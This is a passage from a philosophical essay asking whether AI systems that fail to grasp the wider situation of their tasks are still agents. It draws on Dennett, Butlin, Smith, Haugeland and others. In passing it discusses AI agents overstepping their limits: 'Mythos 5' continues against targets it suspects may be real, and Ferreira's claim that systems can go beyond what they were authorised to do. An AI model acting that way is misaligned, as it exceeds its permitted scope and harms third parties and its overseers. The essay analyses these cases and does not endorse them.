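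This helps the sceptic, who can say that we excuse the pilots' lapse only because we already know they can act. The sceptic can then require only that an agent be *able* to grasp the whole situation, even if it sometimes fails to. The pilots meet this requirement, since the first officer forgot about the light as soon as he noticed the altitude.

But the improved premise still excludes too much. A guide dog learns to disobey when its owner tells it to step in front of a car, so it can take in some facts beyond the command. It is acting when it guides her, even though it will never understand that she is on her way to court and will lose her case if she is late. A two-year-old who posts the car keys through a neighbour's letterbox is also acting, even though he can't understand that his parents are about to miss a flight.

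The sceptic could require only that an agent can take in *some* of what lies outside the sub-task and change course because of it. Current AI agents can do that too. Claudius cancelled its onion contract when an employee mentioned the law against it, and Mythos 5 gave up its original plan in replays that included a line of text explicitly stating that it was on the public internet.

Perhaps these systems have too little of the capacity. In *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, Kasirzadeh and McGeer describe how much of a capacity something has by its *strength*, or how reliably it appears in the right conditions, and its *robustness*, or how wide a range of conditions it appears in. A dog that always sits for its master and never for anyone else has a strong disposition to sit, but not a robust one. Mythos 5's ability to stay within its task was fairly strong straight after a reminder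 but much weaker three turns later, so it wasn't very robust.

If the capacity comes in degrees, the sceptic has to say how much of it an agent needs. An engineer could also make Mythos 5 more dependable by repeating the reminder every turn, but it would be strange if that made it an agent when it wasn't one before.

Missing the situation may not count against calling an AI system an agent. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) compare a language model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his wife's killer. They say he regains through his notes the agency he lost to amnesia. Leonard also leaves himself a misleading note, forgets why he wrote it, and kills a man because of it. He follows his clues expertly but is wrong about what they show. He is still hunting someone, though, which seems enough to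 make him an agent.

### Predicting what it will do

A general theory of agency might give the sceptic a better reason to care about missing the situation. Daniel Dennett's theory is one of the most permissive. The easiest way to predict a chess program's next move is to suppose that it wants to win and knows the rules, then look for a good move. Dennett called this taking the *intentional stance*. Popa's *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* quotes Dennett's claim that anything we can predict and explain this way "is an intentional system, whatever its innards".

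This approach belongs to *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply it to language models. A model can make up a new name for a new thing, and the name seems to refer to that thing although no human author ever used it that way. A library only passes on what people have written, so Lederman and Mahowald take this as evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and therefore a limited form of agency. Lederman and Simon Goldstein have since used interpretationism to ask what ChatGPT wants.

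For an interpretationist, missing the situation usually doesn't count against agency. We explain people's mistakes by their false beliefs, and we can explain an AI system's mistakes the same way. The model in the vending machine simulation tried to restock the machine with goods that hadn't arrived, which makes sense if it believed they had. A mistake of this kind even supports the view that the system has beliefs.

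A system's behaviour would count against calling it an agent if no stable set of beliefs and goals explained it. Mythos 5 gave different answers about whether its targets were real depending on how the question was worded, so assuming it had a settled belief about them doesn't help much in predicting its behaviour. Assuming it was determined to finish the task helps much more. An interpretationist could reasonably be more confident about its goal than about its beliefs.

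Many philosophers think this counts too many things as agents. Ned Block's imaginary machine, which looks up a stored reply to every possible remark, would seem to be one. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider what happens inside a model as well as how it is disposed to act. They argue that language models meet key conditions that several theories set for representing the world. Looking inside a model may show that it represents its sub-task well and the rest of its situation badly or not at all. It would then lack some beliefs we might have expected, but it could still have beliefs about the sub-task and act on them.

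### Learning from the results

Other philosophers look at how a system came to behave as it does. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) contrasts two ways of training a program. In *supervised learning*, the program learns to give the output its trainers want for each input, such as "cat" for a photograph of a cat. Its answer doesn't affect which photograph comes next. In *reinforcement learning*, a program in a maze changes what it meets next with each turn it takes, and it learns which turns eventually lead to a reward. Butlin argues that only systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, because only they learn to use the effects of their own outputs.

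In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) adds that some of these systems may act for reasons if they use a model of their environment to look ahead. A plausible example is a chess program that rejects a move because it would lose the queen three moves later. The program can do this with no information about tournaments, even when it is playing in one. So a system that misses the wider situation can still be a minimal agent in Butlin's sense, and can even, in a sense, act for reasons.

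Language models are a mixed case. They first learn to predict the next word of existing text, which resembles supervised learning, and developers then use reinforcement learning to make them better at long tasks. By Butlin's test, a model that had only learned to predict text would not be an agent, but one that had also learned from the results of its own attempts at programming would have a much better claim to be one.

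Kasirzadeh and McGeer also care about learning, but they ask for more than Butlin does. A traditional chess program, with its rules written in advance, will fall into the same trap every time an opponent sets it. They compare its ability to the fragility of a glass, which the glass did nothing to acquire. A program trained by reinforcement learning, however, acquires its abilities by trying things and getting feedback. Kasirzadeh and McGeer apply Ryle's distinction between habits and skills, and stress his remark that when someone exercises a skill, "the agent is still learning".

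They think the abilities of systems trained this way are a blend that fits neither of Ryle's categories, habit and skill. In the more advanced systems, these abilities are more like skills than habits, though far less adaptable than a person's. But a system can keep them without practising, and an engineer can copy them whole into another system. The simpler systems may also fail in conditions that wouldn't trouble a person, which makes their failures hard to foresee.

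On this view, missing the situation can count against calling a system an agent. A skilled person watches for ways that things could go wrong, so a system that carries on as before when conditions change has something closer to a habit than a skill. How much closer depends on whether the task included noticing the change, as a surgeon's task includes checking the knee.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung assesses a system separately on its goal-directedness, autonomy, power to affect the world directly, long-term planning and ability to act for reasons, rather than giving a single verdict. The agents that wrote research papers would do well on autonomy and goal-directedness, since they worked for six days with little help. They would do worse on acting for reasons, because they gave a fatal objection about the same weight as minor complaints. Missing the situation therefore counts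 against a system on one dimension but not on others.

This seems to be the most accurate way to describe these systems, although it doesn't give a yes or no answer. It also keeps us from treating a gap in one ability as a gap in all of them.

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) treats the failure as more damaging. Ferreira, who works for an AI company and offers no experimental results, thinks an agent needs to judge whether to act at all. Suppose a personal assistant notices a warning from the user's workplace, a burst of family messages and an alert that the user has sat still for hours. It may understand all three and still interrupt at the wrong moment. The example describes a failure to see what matters well, but Ferreira also claims that a system can be "intelligent, capable and locally correct and still lose agency" by going beyond what it was authorised to do.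 A bookkeeper who steals from her employer goes far beyond her authority, but she is still an agent, because otherwise nobody could accuse her of stealing.

### Whose goals are they?

The theories that count most strongly against calling AI systems agents concern where the systems' goals come from. Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions for minimal agency that Barandiaran and two colleagues proposed in 2009 and conclude that language models do not meet them.

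Unlike a bacterium, a language model doesn't keep itself going, and its hardware runs equally well whatever the model computes. It isn't obvious whether we should count the text being processed or the network that processes it as the system. The model's standards of success come from a training process that people designed. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that memory, tools and repeated prompting can make a model more the source of what it does, but they don't think these additions give it goals of its own.

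They refuse to call a language model an agent, but not because it misses the larger situation. Their example of a genuine agent, a bacterium following a trail of sugar, grasps far less than Claudius does. An AI system that understood its situation perfectly would still fail their test.

Barandiaran and Almendros say that a model can find its mistakes when someone asks it to, but never "realises" them unprompted. This now looks too strong. One of the agents in *Agents of Chaos* corrected its own mistaken assumptions while setting up an email service, and the research agents caught every false report from their helper programs. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that somebody else still set the standard by which these were mistakes.

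Their requirement becomes harder to apply when a system's survival depends on its earnings. Suppose Claudius had to pay for its own computing out of the shop's profits and would shut down if it ran out of money. Some things would then be good or bad for its continued running, as food is for a bacterium. It still wouldn't make its own parts, so it might not satisfy Barandiaran and Almendros. But it would be odd if having to pay for computing made Claudius an agent while it went on selling the same cubes at the same loss.

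Popa accepts that AI systems have minimal agency but thinks their goals belong to people. Her main example is a program that monitors someone's mental health. It may learn to recognise warning signs that nobody described to it, and it may set itself smaller goals. But it does this because its designers wanted to help people who are unwell. If it classifies a patient as recovered too early, and the patient becomes ill again, Popa traces responsibility to the people who designed it or judged it suitable for that patient.

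Popa's view fits well with the distinction between a sub-task and its encompassing situation. The program has a task, and people are supposed to have thought about what the task is for. A program that misses the encompassing situation still has minimal agency, and its failure gives us a reason to look at what those people did.

But the origin of a goal can't be all that matters. Evans got her goal from Tennessee Eastman, but she was the one who tried for the highest steady reading, and she cared about doing it well. The goal seems to be hers because she took it up and could have dropped it. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) has the same problem. It denies that current systems have genuine agency, partly because they operate within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives". Nobody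 programmed Claudius to offer a shoplifter a job as a guard. A defender would have to say that the objective behind the offer was fixed in advance, but boundaries that allow such an offer are not very rigid.

### Reckoning and caring

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar station in Greenland detected the rising moon and reported it as a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers who assessed the warning doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, used this incident in a 1985 essay on the limits of correct programs. A program can do exactly what its specification requires and still be wrong if the people who wrote the specification failed to account for something in the world.

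In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Smith distinguished *reckoning* from *judgement*. Reckoning is the kind of calculation computers excel at, including finding patterns in huge amounts of data. Judgement is deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action, and that fits the actual situation. Someone with judgement cares whether her picture of the world matches the world. If the screen shows missiles, she wants to know whether there are missiles, and she will distrust the screen if what it shows makes no sense. Smith thought that AI systems could reckon but not judge, though he didn't claim that no machine could ever judge.

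Smith's book appeared before ChatGPT, and a current model could probably point out that a radar might detect the moon. That is an advance, but Smith could answer that a system can produce the right doubt without being guided by it. Mythos 5 sometimes wrote that its target might be real and went ahead anyway, so its reckoning was good enough to raise the question, but nothing in the system required it to find the answer.

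A better reply is that judgement is a high standard. The crew of flight 401 stopped checking their picture of the flight against the altimeter. Absent-minded people do something similar every day, and they might lack judgement for a whole afternoon without ceasing to be agents. Guide dogs and two-year-olds are agents too, though they may never have had judgement. Smith's distinction helps us decide which decisions to leave to a machine, but it is a poor test of whether the machine acts.

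Smith built on the work of John Haugeland, an American philosopher who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". Haugeland was explaining why they couldn't understand ordinary language. If someone says that she left her raincoat in the bathtub because it was still wet, we know that "it" means the raincoat, because we know why people put raincoats in bathtubs. Models can now handle that sentence easily. But Haugeland thought that some stories take more than common sense, and that to understand a story about shame, a reader needs a life in which he could be ashamed. He later argued that even seeing things as they are requires caring about getting them right and refusing to accept results that make no sense.

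We might reply that an AI agent cares about its task in every way we can observe. It persists, looks for ways round obstacles and corrects its mistakes. Haugeland could answer that it will pursue the opposite goal just as hard if someone changes the prompt, and that nothing else in its existence depends on the result. This is a real difference from Evans, whose effort at the panel was connected to a war, a wage and her pride in her work. But it isn't obvious that the difference is permanent, or that an agent needs so much at stake, since a hired actor may do his best in a part he would happily swap for its opposite.

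Failing to see the whole is also poor evidence of not caring. Colonel Nicholson cared enormously about his bridge, and this kept him from seeing what it was for. If an AI agent did come to care about its task, but about little else, it might become worse at noticing reasons to stop.

### Competence and odd mistakes

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) warns against inferring agency from competence. A system that is very good at a task need not have beliefs, plans and intentions like ours. A model may speak in the first person, in a friendly and consistent tone, because developers trained it and designed its interface to do so. Its manner is therefore weak evidence that there is a single subject with stable goals behind it. We should say which tasks a system does reliably, and argue separately for any claim about its agency.

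A system's competence may also come partly from the people using the model. Lin describes two trials in which doctors used GPT-4 to work through the same written cases. In the first, access to the model barely improved their diagnoses. In the second, the doctors and the model assessed each case independently, and the model then combined the two assessments. The doctors' accuracy rose to between 82 and 85%, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources. The improvement depended on how the doctors worked with the model, so the results show little about what the model itself understood.

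The opposite mistake is to conclude that a system was never an agent because it did something ridiculous. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about strange intelligence, one odd error tells us little about a system's other abilities. The research agents' reliance on a few hand-picked examples would then be weak evidence that their whole performance was a trick. Lin criticises a similar dismissal by people who treat a model's lack of a body, or its origins in predicting words, as proof that it understands nothing.

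In both cases people rely on a link that holds fairly well in humans. Someone who can discuss a contract intelligently usually has intentions about it, and someone who can't see an obvious objection usually can't do the difficult parts either. With AI systems we have to check each ability separately.

### Agent, responsible agent, moral patient

"Is it an agent?" can be any of three questions that need different answers: whether the system acts at all, whether it can be responsible for what it does, or whether its agency gives us a reason to care about what happens to it.

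A thing can act without grasping the whole situation it is in. People and animals do so, and none of the more plausible theories of minimal agency requires such a grasp. Some current AI systems are probably agents, unless agents must sustain themselves as organisms do.

A responsible agent must also be able to respond to reasons. Kasirzadeh and McGeer argue that skilled people are responsible for their performance in a basic sense, because they can recognise reasons for doing it differently, explain what they did and learn from criticism. They think it is an open question whether AI systems can do this. Moral responsibility would also require responding to moral reasons, such as the fact that a plan will hurt someone, and many of those reasons lie outside the sub-task. A system that could never recognise the harm its work was doing would not be to blame for it, just as a two-year-old would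 not be.

But responsibility requires only the *capacity* to grasp the facts that make an action harmful or forbidden, and to change course because of them. We blame a careless driver partly because she could have looked. So the sceptic's improved premise, which was wrong about agents in general, is roughly right about responsible ones. They still don't have to understand everything their work is part of.

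We also let people take on responsibility gradually. An eight-year-old may be responsible for feeding the cat but not for driving a car. We could try the same with AI agents, but it would be harder because the gaps in their understanding are less predictable than a child's. An agent that stops when told outright about a danger may ignore a strong hint. For now, it makes sense to hold the people who build and deploy AI agents responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Lin discusses, a tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's misinformation and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible.

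Some philosophers worry that this will leave a *responsibility gap*, in which a system makes a harmful choice and neither it nor any person is suitably responsible. Popa thinks the gap appears only if we forget the human goals that the system serves. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, go further and deny that agency is a property of an individual. They argue that people attribute agency to one another and to machines in particular social settings, and that companies have an incentive to encourage this because it shifts blame to their products. On this view, missing the situation matters only if it changes how people treat the system. That seems wrong about the bacterium, since bacteria swam towards sugar long before there were people to attribute agency to them. But Timaite and Castelle are right to ask who benefits from the attribution. If we call Mythos 5 reckless, we should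 remember that people built an exercise with a live internet connection and told the model that it had none.

Blaming a machine might still be useful. Kasirzadeh and McGeer suggest that holding someone to account can teach them what they failed to consider, and perhaps a machine could learn this without suffering. But criticizing a deployed model doesn't usually change it. Its developers have to use the criticism to train a new version, so reaching them matters more than reaching the model.

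Moral status is a separate question. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that AI systems might come to matter morally for their own sake, either because they are conscious or because they have *robust agency*. They described several levels of it. An *intentional* agent pursues goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. A *reflective* agent can also consider whether to endorse its own beliefs and desires, and a *rational* agent can assess whether they are justified. They thought there was a realistic chance that some AI systems would before long reach a level that matters morally, but did not claim that any current system had. Dung (2025) also asks whether and how agency can contribute to moral status.

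None of these levels requires understanding the wider situation. In the film *The Truman Show*, Truman has lived since birth in a television studio, surrounded by actors, and believes it is an ordinary town. He is wrong about almost everything outside his immediate tasks, but his plans to travel and to find a woman he loves matter as much as anyone's. The deception wrongs him partly because he has those plans. He eventually discovers the truth, but his plans would have mattered just as much if he had never been able to.

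Truman is also conscious, so his case can't show that agency alone would be enough for moral status. Many philosophers think that nothing can matter to a being that feels nothing, however well it plans. If they are right, robust agency without consciousness gives an AI system no moral status, and understanding its situation wouldn't change that. If they are wrong, it would matter whether the system has aims that it can reflect on and endorse. In either case, Haugeland's question of whether anything matters to the system is more relevant than whether it understands its situation.
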